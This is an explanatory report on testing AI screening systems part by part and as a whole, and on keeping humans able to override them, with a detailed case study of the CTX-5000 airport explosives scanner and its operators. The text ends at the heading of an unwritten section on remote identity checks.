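# Testing AI screening systems part by part and as a whole, and keeping humans able to override them

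## How a screening pipeline works and how its errors add up

Screening means checking many people or items, most of them harmless, to find the few that need action. Airports screen luggage for explosives. Firms that open accounts online screen identity documents and faces for fraud. Companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences customers request, and health services screen women for breast cancer with X-rays called mammograms. AI systems now do part of this work in all four fields, usually by scoring each case or marking a suspicious spot. People do much of the rest, including reviewing what the machine has marked and deciding what happens next.

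A good test result for the scanner or the model alone doesn't show how well the whole pipeline finds dangers, or whether the people in it can catch and reverse the machine's mistakes, which is usually why they are there. Both depend on simple arithmetic, and the answers are often surprising when dangers are rare.

### From capture to action

At an airport, a scanner produces an image of a suitcase. A model scores how closely the contents resemble an explosive, and the machine flags the bag if the score is above a set threshold. A human reviewer looks at the flagged image and either clears the bag or lets the alarm stand, in which case an officer opens the bag. Capture, model, threshold, human review and action together make up the pipeline, which includes every rule and human step from input to decision. For a mammogram, the action is a letter calling the woman back for more tests, and for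 a DNA order it may be a refusal.

Errors can enter at any of these steps, including those that people don't usually think of as AI. People who test biometric devices, which recognise a person by a fingerprint, face or iris, recognised this early. In *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) set out how to run tests that help predict performance in the field. They separate the error of a single comparison (this face against that stored photograph) from the error of the final decision, which also depends on how many attempts the rules allow, how many stored records the system searches and whether the camera got a usable image. The two error rates can differ greatly. Suppose a face matcher wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, and a checkpoint compares every traveller with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs. If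 the comparisons err independently, about 63% of travellers who are not on the list will match somebody on it, even though the matcher performs as it did in testing.

The people who run the pipeline choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangers but also flags more harmless items. Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* gives an example from online therapy for depression and anxiety, where a model predicted with 87% accuracy whether a patient would improve. A wrong prediction of improvement could leave a struggling patient without extra help, while a wrong prediction of failure led to unneeded care. The clinical team could reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other without changing overall accuracy, so they could not tell from the 87% alone which patients would get the wrong care.

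### Four levels of test

A component test measures one part of the pipeline on inputs chosen for that part, such as the model on a stored library of bag images. An integration test measures a part on the real output of the parts before it, such as the model on images from the airport's own scanner, or the reviewer on the bags that the model flags. A whole-system test, also called an end-to-end test, measures the final decisions of the full pipeline, including its human reviewers. Testers might send dummy explosives through a working checkpoint and count how many reach the gate. An outcome test measures whether using the pipeline changes real-world results, such as whether fewer women are later diagnosed with cancers that screening missed.

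Tests at higher levels are closer to what people care about but harder to run. In Mansfield and Wayman's scheme for biometric testing, a technology evaluation runs competing algorithms on one fixed database, so anyone can repeat it. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system in a simulated application. An operational evaluation takes place at a real site with its real users, where conditions never repeat exactly and the tester may struggle to find out who was an impostor. According to the ISO/IEC biometric testing standard (2007), the large majority of tests are technology or scenario evaluations rather than tests at real sites.

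Tests at the lower levels are still useful, because a failure of the whole system does not show what caused it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from the country's AI safety institute, warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may fail once developers combine it with filters, databases and tools. It also recommends component tests for diagnosis. If a system leaks private data, the evaluator needs to know whether the leak happens when the system uses a tool or when it writes its answer, because the repairs differ. However, AI systems are hard to split into parts that can be tested separately, for reasons that NIST, the US standards institute, has described.

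Integration tests find faults that arise from how parts interact. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) examined medical image systems in which one component retrieves evidence and another reasons from it. When retrieval used a crop of the image, the components were both wrong and in agreement in 71% of faulty cases. When it used the full image, they mostly failed separately. Component tests would have had trouble predicting this difference because the components were the same and only their input had changed.

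Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its purpose. Machine learning weakens verification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the specification of a learned component is in effect a set of training examples, and no set of examples covers every possible input. A model can handle all of its training examples correctly and still fail on a kind of bag that they didn't include.

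### The rates, and a worked example

Sensitivity, which aviation security calls the probability of detection, is the share of true dangers that the pipeline flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Medicine usually reports specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true dangers. To calculate any of these measures, a tester needs a reference standard, the best available record of which cases were truly dangerous.

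In this invented example, 10 of 100,000 items are dangerous. The machine flags 95% of the dangerous items (its sensitivity) and 20% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). A human reviewer sees only the flagged items, keeps 90% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones. The results below include fractions of an item because they are averages over many such batches.

| | Dangerous items (of 10) | Harmless items (of 99,990) | Predictive value |
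|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags | 9.5 | 19,998 | about 0.05% |
| Reviewer keeps the flag | 8.55 | about 1,000 | about 0.85% |

The system's sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Its false alarm rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, because the reviewer lets 5% of the false alarms stand. Its predictive value is 8.55 ÷ (8.55 + 999.9), or about 0.85%.

Review raises predictive value about eighteenfold, from roughly one real danger in 2,100 flagged items to still only one in 118 final alarms. But it can only lower sensitivity. In each batch, it removes some 19,000 false alarms and almost one real danger. A vendor could truthfully advertise a machine that detects 95% of dangers, and an airport could truthfully report that its staff correctly judge at least 90% of real alarms and at least 90% of false ones, while the pipeline misses about one danger in seven.

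Predictive value is low here because harmless items outnumber dangerous ones 9,999 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate yields many more false alarms than true ones. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a starker example, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. A test with perfect sensitivity and no false positives has a predictive value of 100%, but one false positive per 13,000 healthy people lowers that to 4.9%. Also cutting sensitivity to 90% lowers it only slightly further, to 4.5%. Buyers should therefore look first at the false alarm rate if they want alarms worth acting on, or at sensitivity if they mainly want to avoid missing a danger. Predictive value also depends on how common the danger is, so a figure from one airport or clinic does not apply to another where the danger is more or less common.

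### Serial and parallel arrangements

The example is a serial arrangement, in which both the machine and the reviewer must flag an item for it to count as an alarm. In a parallel arrangement, the reviewer reads every item, and a flag from either the machine or the reviewer is enough. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the medical names for these rules, "believe the negative" when both tests must be positive and "believe the positive" when only one must be.

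Suppose the same reviewer reads all 100,000 items, detects 90% of the dangers, wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items and errs independently of the machine. A danger now escapes only if both miss it, which has probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so sensitivity rises to 0.995. A harmless item passes only if both clear it, which has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the false alarm rate rises to 0.24. The pipeline produces about 24,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and the reviewer reads five times as many items. Raising sensitivity from 0.855 to 0.995 is a big gain when a missed danger can bring down an aircraft. Whether it justifies opening 23,000 more bags depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which the error rates don't measure.

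Real pipelines often combine parallel and serial steps. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a tool that marks suspicious features on mammograms. The designers meant the reader to examine the films alone, then look at the tool's marks and reconsider. Noticing a tumour is a parallel step, since either the reader or the tool can detect it. But only the reader judges whether a noticed feature is cancer, so the pipeline also fails whenever the reader sees the tumour and dismisses it. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that readers keep to the intended order, since looking at the films and the marks together is quicker and little in a clinic prevents it. The tool's output can then influence how readers interpret everything they see, and the parallel model no longer applies.

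### When the machine and the reviewer miss the same cases

Multiplying the rates in the serial example was safe because the reviewer's 90% was a rate for dangerous items *that the machine had already flagged*. The chance that both detect a danger always equals the machine's sensitivity times the reviewer's sensitivity on the dangerous items the machine flags. An integration test measures that second number. If the reviewer's rate instead comes from a separate component test on a fresh set of items, multiplying is risky because it assumes independent errors, meaning that a danger that fools the machine is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer.

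Without that assumption, for a machine with sensitivity s1 and a reviewer with sensitivity s2,

P(both detect) = s1 × s2 + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the two tend to succeed on the same cases, and so tend to miss the same cases. The same term enters the chance of a double miss:

P(both miss) = (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) + covariance.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for paratuberculosis in sheep, uses these formulas for serial and parallel testing, along with two corresponding formulas for specificity.

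With the example's sensitivities of 0.95 for the machine and 0.90 for the reviewer, a modest covariance of 0.02 raises serial sensitivity slightly, from 0.855 to 0.875, because more of the reviewer's misses are dangers that the machine has also missed. The probability that both miss a danger rises fivefold, from 0.005 to 0.025, and parallel sensitivity falls from 0.995 to 0.975. Shared blind spots therefore do the most harm when the second party is there to catch what the first missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general pattern: with positive dependence, the second test becomes more sensitive among the first test's positives and less sensitive among its negatives. Here the reviewer detects 92% of the dangers that the machine caught but only 50% of those it missed. The 50% figure is the relevant one for anyone relying on a human to catch the machine's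 misses, but testing the reviewer alone gives 90%.

The same algebra applies to false alarms. If the harmless items that look suspicious to the machine also look suspicious to people, the serial false alarm rate could rise from 0.01 to as much as 0.05, which would mean opening about 5,000 bags instead of 1,000.

Errors can also be correlated in real test data. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed the records of 1,309 patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, calling a patient positive when either test was positive should have raised sensitivity from 0.900 to 0.990. Sensitivity stayed at 0.900 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are very few, and repeating an identical test is about the least diverse check possible. But the correlation also appeared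 among the 1,299 patients without cancer, a large enough group for a more reliable estimate. Their observed specificity was 0.864, compared with the 0.811 expected under independence.

Humans and machines differ more than two runs of one test, and their misses only partly overlap. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, ran two AI models on cancers that a pair of radiologists had missed at an earlier screening. The models detected 83% and 80% of these cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. Cases that are hard for radiologists are therefore somewhat harder for the models too, but the models still caught most of them. This is encouraging for parallel use, but sensitivity alone doesn't measure how many healthy women the models would flag.

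Building the parts separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program. Across a million tests each, the versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted, because some inputs are simply hard. The paper proposes that a hospital measure how often clinicians and a language model make errors on the same cases before it adopts the model as a second opinion. Clinicians record their own judgement first, the model works from the same information, and an evaluator sorts every case by whether both were right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. In the paper's invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in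 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%, about twice as many.

Checking whether errors are independent is a sound idea, but it takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if both members of a pair err on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. They calculate that a pair whose errors truly are independent would demonstrate it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals have 20,000 cases with a settled diagnosis available for an audit. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers typically do not report dependence between tests, and that analysts commonly assume independence partly for that reason.

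In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a ten-stage AI pipeline for reviewing medical literature. If each stage is 95% accurate, the whole pipeline is about 60% accurate, assuming that errors are independent and that any error makes the final result wrong. Lin and Yeh consider that figure much too pessimistic, because people correct some errors along the way and many errors do not cause others, but they have no measured figure to replace it. Multiplying component rates gives a rough first estimate that can be too high or too low, and only a test of the whole pipeline can replace it.

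Overlap also explains why a better machine may barely improve the pipeline. Strigini and colleagues give an example with made-up but realistic rates, in which 90% of cancers in ordinary use are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The reader misses 18% of easy cancers when the machine has failed to mark them and 14% when it has marked them. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 90% without a mark and 40% with one. Together, the reader and machine miss 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut the machine's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, the pair still misses 18.7%, because readers were already finding most of those cancers. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the figure to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, the reader would dismiss 14% of the easy cancers and 40% of the difficult ones despite the marks. To reduce misses further, the hospital would have to change how readers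 respond to the marks.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs 300 dangerous items through a pipeline and it catches every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is above 30. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/300, or 1%, but the pipeline could still miss nearly one dangerous item in a hundred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero.

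For the miss rate, n counts only the dangerous items. A trial on the 100,000 items of the earlier example would include only ten dangerous ones, so even if the pipeline caught them all, the exact bound on its miss rate would be about 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about three million items if dangerous items were equally rare. The bound also applies to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 test items are liquid explosives, the miss rate for liquids could still be 10% even if the pipeline catches all 30.

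False alarms have the same problem. The 100% predictive value in *The First Positive* was based on zero false positives in 13,000. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make the predictive value about 1.7%. A record of that length without a false positive is therefore too short to show whether the test's alarms are always right or nearly always wrong.

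Dangers are rare, so testers add more of them to a trial, which distorts the result. Strigini and colleagues describe a mammography trial in which cancers were far more common than among screened women, where the rate is under 1%. Readers who expect cancer in every third film may look harder than readers who expect it once a day. The mix of easy and difficult cancers also affects the result. In the numerical example above, a trial in which 20% of cancers are difficult gives a miss rate of 23.5%, against 18.9% in ordinary use, even though nobody's skill has changed. An analyst can correct for the mix by reweighting each class of case. The change in the readers' alertness is harder to correct for, because it alters the error rates within each class.

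The rule of three also assumes that the test items are independent draws from what the pipeline will screen later. Three hundred variations on one bomb design are closer to one trial than to 300. The assumption is especially weak where an adversary or a new disease can introduce something novel. The National Academies report concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether the novel items in a test set represent those that will appear later.

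### Where the human sits, and what an override needs

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's decision in a particular case. Official guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for oversight but, as Amoei and colleagues complain, rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works. Its place in the pipeline determines which errors a person can correct.

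A radiologist who reads every mammogram alongside the machine's marks decides each case, and can in principle correct both false alarms and misses. A reviewer who sees only flagged items can correct false alarms but not misses. In the worked example, reviewers see only 20% of the items, so only those items are "human-reviewed". The machine misses an average of 0.5 dangerous items per batch, and even careful reviewers cannot catch items they never see.

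A supervisor who monitors the system watches alarm counts and test results and can move the threshold or switch the machine off, but doesn't decide individual cases. If a scanner drifts and the flag rate jumps from 20% to 30%, the supervisor will notice within the hour. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. If the machine's sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.50, the average number of flags per batch would drop only from 20,007.5 to 20,003, while chance alone moves the count by more than a hundred. The supervisor would miss the loss unless somebody regularly put known dangers into the stream and checked whether the machine flagged them.

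A person who is able to see an error may still not correct it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It makes the human more likely to fail when the machine does, so errors that were independent in separate tests become linked once the two work together. In a 2026 randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

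Automation bias is hard to diagnose from a pipeline's ordinary records. Readers might do badly when the machine fails because they trusted it, or because those cases were hard for everybody. Strigini and colleagues admit that their index of the machine's influence cannot separate these explanations. Having the same people judge the same cases with and without the machine makes them easier to separate. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed such a study, in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms both ways. They warned that common assessment methods may miss cases where the computer makes decisions worse.

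To override a machine, a reviewer needs information, time, competence and authority. The word "suspicious" and a score of 0.87 give the reviewer no basis for disagreeing, so the reviewer also needs evidence such as the scan itself and the ability to request another angle. At one minute each, the 20,000 flagged items in the example take about 333 hours to review. If a manager budgets only 100 hours, perhaps without realising the effect, most items will get only a glance. Reviewers must also be competent at the task and know the machine's tendencies, such as which materials it confuses with explosives. A reviewer who sees one real danger in 2,100 flags gets little practice at recognising one.

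Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper. A reviewer may have the formal right to clear an alarm but expect blame for every cleared bag that turns out to be dangerous and none for a needless search. It is then sensible for the reviewer to agree with the machine. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, that disagreements go to an independent second clinician, and that named people have the power to pause the tool. The order also affects the model's answers. In another trial they cite, a language model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, against 3% when it answered first.

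## Airport explosives detection: a certified machine and its operators

US airports screen checked luggage much as in the serial example above. A machine flags some bags, and an operator looks only at those. In the 1990s the US government tested one such machine, InVision's CTX-5000, alone and with its operators at the same airport. Comparing the two results shows what the operators did with the machine's correct and false alarms.

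### From scan to decision

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through a bag from many angles, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections of the contents. Software then looks for explosives indirectly, by estimating the material properties of each item and comparing them with criteria the government has set for explosives, according to a National Academies committee on false alarms. According to Martz and Crawford (2009) in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, the algorithm separates the image into objects, then estimates each object's density and mass and, on some scanners, its atomic number. It raises an alarm if the values match a known explosive and there is enough of the material. Some harmless goods also set off the alarm because they have the same density as an explosive.

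When the algorithm raises an alarm, an operator examines the bag on a screen. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, write that the operator saw X-ray and CT images, an outline around the suspicious region, and details such as the object's density and mass. An operator who couldn't tell whether the bag was safe had to declare it suspect, which led to further checks. In the later systems that Martz and Crawford describe, officers open a suspect bag or test it for traces of explosive, and call a bomb disposal team if they still can't clear it.

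This on-screen alarm resolution exists because of false alarms. Cormier and Fobes wrote that the CTX-5000 could detect explosives only by flagging many more bags than staff could search by hand. Bags it didn't flag went to the aircraft without an operator seeing them, so operators could correct its false alarms but not its misses.

### What the certification test measured

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then responsible for aviation security, tested the CTX-5000 for certification in 1996. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives the results. Testers used 150 bags containing explosive devices, 25 for each of six explosives, and scanned each bag in four orientations, for 600 scans in total. They measured false alarms and speed on 1,000 other bags. Scanning 150 bags four times each gives weaker evidence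 than scanning 600 different bags would, for the reason given earlier about variations on one bomb design.

The government classifies the detection rate a machine must reach and the false alarm rate it may not exceed, so the Academies could publish results only as percentages of those limits. The CTX-5000 reached 106% of the required detection rate and 90% of the permitted false alarm rate, at 245 bags an hour.

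These figures describe one setting of the machine. A 1993 National Academies test protocol distinguishes certification, which ends in a pass or a fail under specified conditions, from parametric testing, which measures detection and false alarms at a range of sensitivity settings. InVision's next model, the CTX-5500, performed very differently in two modes that the FAA certified. In one mode, it scanned 264 bags an hour, with detection at 106% of the required rate and false alarms at 60% of the limit. In the faster mode, it scanned 362 bags an hour, but detection fell to exactly the required rate and false alarms rose to 95% of the limit.

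The certification test also left out the operators. A 1999 National Academies report defines a certified explosives-detection system as a self-contained unit, made up of one or more devices, that has passed the FAA's test. Cormier and Fobes, writing for the FAA, defined the system as the machine and its operators working together. By their definition, the FAA had certified only one component. Certification still tested machines without operators after the CTX-5000, as Martz and Crawford reported in 2009. The test bags also contained no fragile, perishable or valuable items, so they did not represent passengers' luggage.

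### What happened in San Francisco

In 1995, the FAA started a demonstration project to find out how the machine performed in the field. It installed two CTX-5000s in Atlanta and one each in San Francisco and Manila. The project included four open tests and one blind test, in which a "red team" played the attacker. The FAA measured false alarms throughout on real passengers' bags. The table compares the certification results with those of open testing in San Francisco, where detection was measured with 131 test items.

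| | Detection (% of required rate) | False alarms (% of permitted rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Certification, machine alone | 106 | 90 |
| San Francisco, machine alone | 102 | 150 |
| San Francisco, machine with operator | 89 | 5 |

The machine detected explosives about as well at the airport as in the laboratory. But passengers' luggage set off false alarms about two-thirds more often than the certification bags had. The operators removed nearly all of these false alarms, but in doing so they lowered the detection rate from just above the required level to well below it.

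Cormier and Fobes give a formula for isolating the operator's contribution, which is the serial formula run backwards. Because operators judge only the bags that the machine flags, the share of alarms they uphold equals the rate for the whole system divided by the rate for the machine. The classified values cancel out. If X is the required detection rate and Y is the permitted false alarm rate, then

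share of correct alarms upheld = 0.89X ÷ 1.02X ≈ 0.87

share of false alarms upheld = 0.05Y ÷ 1.50Y ≈ 0.03.

So operators were good at telling correct alarms from false ones. They dismissed about 97% of the false alarms and upheld a correct alarm about 26 times as often as a false one. But they also dismissed about 13% of the correct alarms, and so missed explosives that the machine had detected.

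The published percentages also limit how high the classified requirement could have been. A machine can't detect more than 100% of the test items, so if 106% of the requirement was achievable, the requirement was at most about 94%. The machine and operator together therefore detected at most about 84% of the items in San Francisco. This broke no rule, because the requirement applied only to the machine.

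The 13% is a rough estimate. With 131 test items, it represents at most about 16 dismissed alarms, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 20%. San Francisco also had only three or four CTX-5000 operators in 1996, according to Cormier and Fobes, so the result may reflect those few people more than operators in general. However, the Academies report that operators also reduced detection in the blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta. They don't give figures for those tests, but a few unlucky decisions would not easily explain a drop at both airports.

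The Academies' report is also inconsistent about the machine's false alarms. Its table gives the rate as 150% *of* the permitted rate, or one and a half times the limit. The accompanying text describes the San Francisco rate as 113% to 150% *higher* than the standard, which would be more than twice the limit, and cites data reviewed by the Department of Transportation's inspector general that suggested rates up to 169% higher. The wording in the text may be a mistake, but readers can't check it without the classified figures. The discrepancy makes little difference to the estimate for operators. If the machine's rate was two and a half times the limit, they dismissed 98% of false alarms instead of 97%.

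Review also slowed the line. In the first open test, operators took an average of 50 seconds to resolve an alarm, a rate of 72 alarms an hour. At the 245 bags an hour measured in certification, one operator would fall behind if more than about 29% of bags raised an alarm. Operators became faster in later tests, but frequent alarms and slow resolution together still limited how many bags the system could handle.

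### Testing operators while they work

Even an accurate result from a trial like this goes out of date, because operators change with experience. Cormier and Fobes expected even well-trained operators to get worse on the job. Operators almost never see a real bomb, so they forget how to examine one. Nearly every alarm they uphold turns out to be false, often with unpleasant consequences, so they gradually become more willing to clear bags. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, because operators learn to distrust the machine's alarms.

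Threat image projection is meant to counter and measure this decline. Software inserts a stored image of a bag containing a fictional threat into the stream of real bags, records the operator's decision and then reveals that the image was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports around the world use the method. Operators see threat images more often and get feedback that real work almost never provides.

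For the CTX-5000, Cormier and Fobes planned to insert one image per 75 bags on average, at irregular intervals. About 80% of the images would show bombs, and the rest would be false alarms. A log would record who was on duty, the type of alarm, the operator's decision and how long it took. This would directly measure the share of correct alarms that operators dismiss, which can only be calculated by division from the San Francisco results.

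Projecting threats during live work can also produce more data than an occasional exam. The plan included a separate test away from live work, with 15 correct and 15 false alarms. An operator who dismisses 13% of correct alarms would still have about a one in eight chance of dismissing none of the 15 correct ones. The plan also called for some 60 projected threats over about two weeks, enough to make a perfect score by such an operator very unlikely. But even 60 threats would measure that operator's rate only to within about nine percentage points.

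The method has several weaknesses, most of which Cormier and Fobes planned to check. The library of images was small, so operators might start to recognise them. Traces of editing might also show operators which images had been inserted. To check for this, the testers would compare how operators treated inserted false alarms and natural ones. Operators who were more suspicious of the inserted ones had probably learned to spot the fakes. Supervisors sometimes helped with a decision or overruled it, in which case the score reflected more than one person's judgment.

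The method tested only the operator, because each stored threat arrived with its alarm already attached. If the scanner had stopped detecting one of the six explosives, the operators' scores would not have changed. The operators also saw a fictional threat about once an hour, so their scores may not apply at an airport that switches the projection off.

### What airports recorded after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and required explosive detection systems to scan all checked bags by the end of 2002. TSA prioritized installing machines quickly and deployed about 1,500, by Martz and Crawford's count.

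Routine use at airports should have produced far more evidence than the San Francisco trial, but the panel that reviewed the CTX-5000 complained that it could not get performance data from the more than 40 machines then in service. The National Academies committee on false alarms, which met in 2008 and 2009, found the same problem on a larger scale. TSA recognised that false alarm rates could be substantially higher at airports than in certification. Its equipment could record false alarms and their causes in many ways, but nobody collected or analysed the records comprehensively.

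The committee heard estimates of the overall false alarm rate from officials, airports and manufacturers, but found no hard data for the whole system. It could not readily find out even what share of bags the machines had failed to scan properly. Those bags go straight to the inspection room, so operators cannot clear them on screen. The committee therefore could not work out how much each cause contributed to false alarms, or how much staff time better software would save. TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year.

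False alarms may also make operators worse at finding bombs. The committee cited studies suggesting that people who have come to expect a harmless explanation are less likely to recognise a real threat. If that is right, reducing false alarms may help operators find more bombs without making the scanner more sensitive. The San Francisco figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the FAA did not vary the machine's false alarm rate to see how operators responded.

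There was even less evidence on detection. Martz and Crawford mention that an expert committee heard none showing that detection rates in the field matched those in certification. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because TSA can't test live explosives in a working airport. But it matters because machines deteriorate. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that some airport equipment for detecting traces of explosive or testing bottled liquids was not performing as intended when the Department of Homeland Security evaluated it in 2015 and 2016. In 2023, according to Passenger Terminal Today, the GAO still maintained that certification before purchase and daily calibration do not ensure that a machine keeps meeting detection requirements.

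TSA's substitute is an image quality test, which checks whether a scanner's images are still as good as they were in the laboratory. TSA now uses these tests for checked-luggage scanners, which GAO called notable progress. However, GAO's *Air Cargo Security* found a weakness in a similar test of a CT scanner for cargo. TSA had relied on the manufacturer's own test kit without independently confirming that it captured every way performance could degrade, and had not collected the kit's underlying measurements. A better kit would solve that problem but would still test only the scanner.

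### Algorithms that look for weapons

Officers have traditionally looked at every image of a carry-on bag. That is starting to change as CT scanners replace older X-ray machines at checkpoints. TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by July 2026, according to AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*. Developers now offer machine learning algorithms that flag guns, knives and other prohibited items in these scanners' images.

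One early field study took place at the Las Vegas airport, then called McCarran International. Airport Improvement reported that TSA tried an algorithm at a working checkpoint there for two weeks. The contractor Leidos had trained it on thousands of labelled images. Officers still examined every image, and the algorithm marked possible threats as a second check. TSA wanted to hear the officers' opinions and evaluate the proposed way of working, and Airport Improvement's report includes no detection or false alarm rates. The algorithm still had to go through certification and qualification, in which TSA checks that a product meets its detection and operational standards.

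In the long term, developers want officers to see only the images that the algorithm flags, which the industry calls "alarm-only viewing" or "image on alarm only". That would replace the parallel arrangement that TSA tried in Las Vegas with a serial one like San Francisco's, and officers could no longer notice a gun that the algorithm had missed.

Detection could still improve, because officers who miss things when they look at thousands of harmless bags may do better with a small number of flagged ones. Alarm-only viewing will find more weapons only if the algorithm's sensitivity multiplied by the officers' sensitivity on flagged bags exceeds the officers' present sensitivity on all bags. A study in which officers view every bag cannot measure how well they would do if they saw only the flagged ones. Other research offered little help at the time. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray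 Screening of Cabin Baggage* noted that only a few studies had examined automation as an aid to baggage screeners.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566 of 10 March 2023* already allows approved software to analyse cabin bag images in place of a screener when an airport uses an explosive detection system. A screener must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. If the software raises an alarm for a prohibited item, the screener must resolve it to their own satisfaction. The EU's AI Act leaves such screening equipment largely to aviation law.

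The regulation is stricter about explosives. Staff must generally resolve an explosives alarm on a cabin bag by screening the bag again with an additional method, so an operator can't dismiss it from the image alone. On equipment installed before July 2023 and used without the new software, however, the screener may clear the alarm unless the object's identity is unclear. A second method removes the step at which San Francisco's operators lost detections, but it takes more time and can introduce new errors.

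The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) published the newest European test results in a list updated on July 28. The list shows that software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, meets Standard 1, one of three standards for these algorithms. The entries specify what the laboratories tested, including the scanner model, the software version, the tray part numbers and the document that sets out how staff use the system. But they don't include detection or false alarm rates, so an outsider can't compare the two products or tell how far either exceeds the standard.

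ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that it applies only to the listed configuration. People easily read too much into a listing, however. Security World Market, for example, reported Smiths Detection's result as an ECAC certification. National authorities decide whether airports may use the equipment. The Netherlands approved Smiths Detection's algorithm in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*), about a year and a half before it appeared on the European list.

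Tying a result to an exact configuration makes clear what the laboratory tested but slows updates. Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), in *ALERT AATR Final Report*, explain that the US government certifies detection hardware and software against a specific list of objects and materials. If the list changes, the developer must go through certification again. They propose certifying an adaptable algorithm once and letting TSA give it new lists without a full retest. This would speed the response to new threats, but the original certificate would be weaker evidence of how well the algorithm detects items added later.

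In the summer of 2026, two companies announced US certifications for software that detects prohibited items. In July, SeeTrue (2026) announced the first TSA certification of AI software for use with the Analogic ConneCT scanner, and said that several airports had installed its software in some lanes for the football World Cup. In August, Smiths Detection announced a certification called Level 2AB, according to Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026). The company described this both as a certification for prohibited-item software and as proof of meeting TSA's most rigorous standard for detecting explosives. Neither announcement gives an error rate, such as how often the software misses a knife.

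In ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a paper that the US presented to other countries' aviation authorities, TSA advises measuring how each part of an AI system performs, evaluating the whole system, documenting the test methods and making sure that humans can oversee it. Much of the paper concerns synthetic images, which let testers try rare threats safely and repeat a test exactly. The Department of Homeland Security released 250 such X-ray images to developers in July, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. These images can help test an algorithm, but tests of how officers respond to its alarms must include officers.

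TSA has begun to try alarm-only viewing with real officers and passengers. In June 2026 SeeTrue announced that the agency had used SeeTrue's software in a field assessment at Nashville's airport, after laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration in Las Vegas (SeeTrue, 2026). Such a trial could produce a modern version of the San Francisco table, with one row for the software and another for the software with its officers, but the announcement doesn't include either set of results.

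## Remote identity checks: three components tested separately

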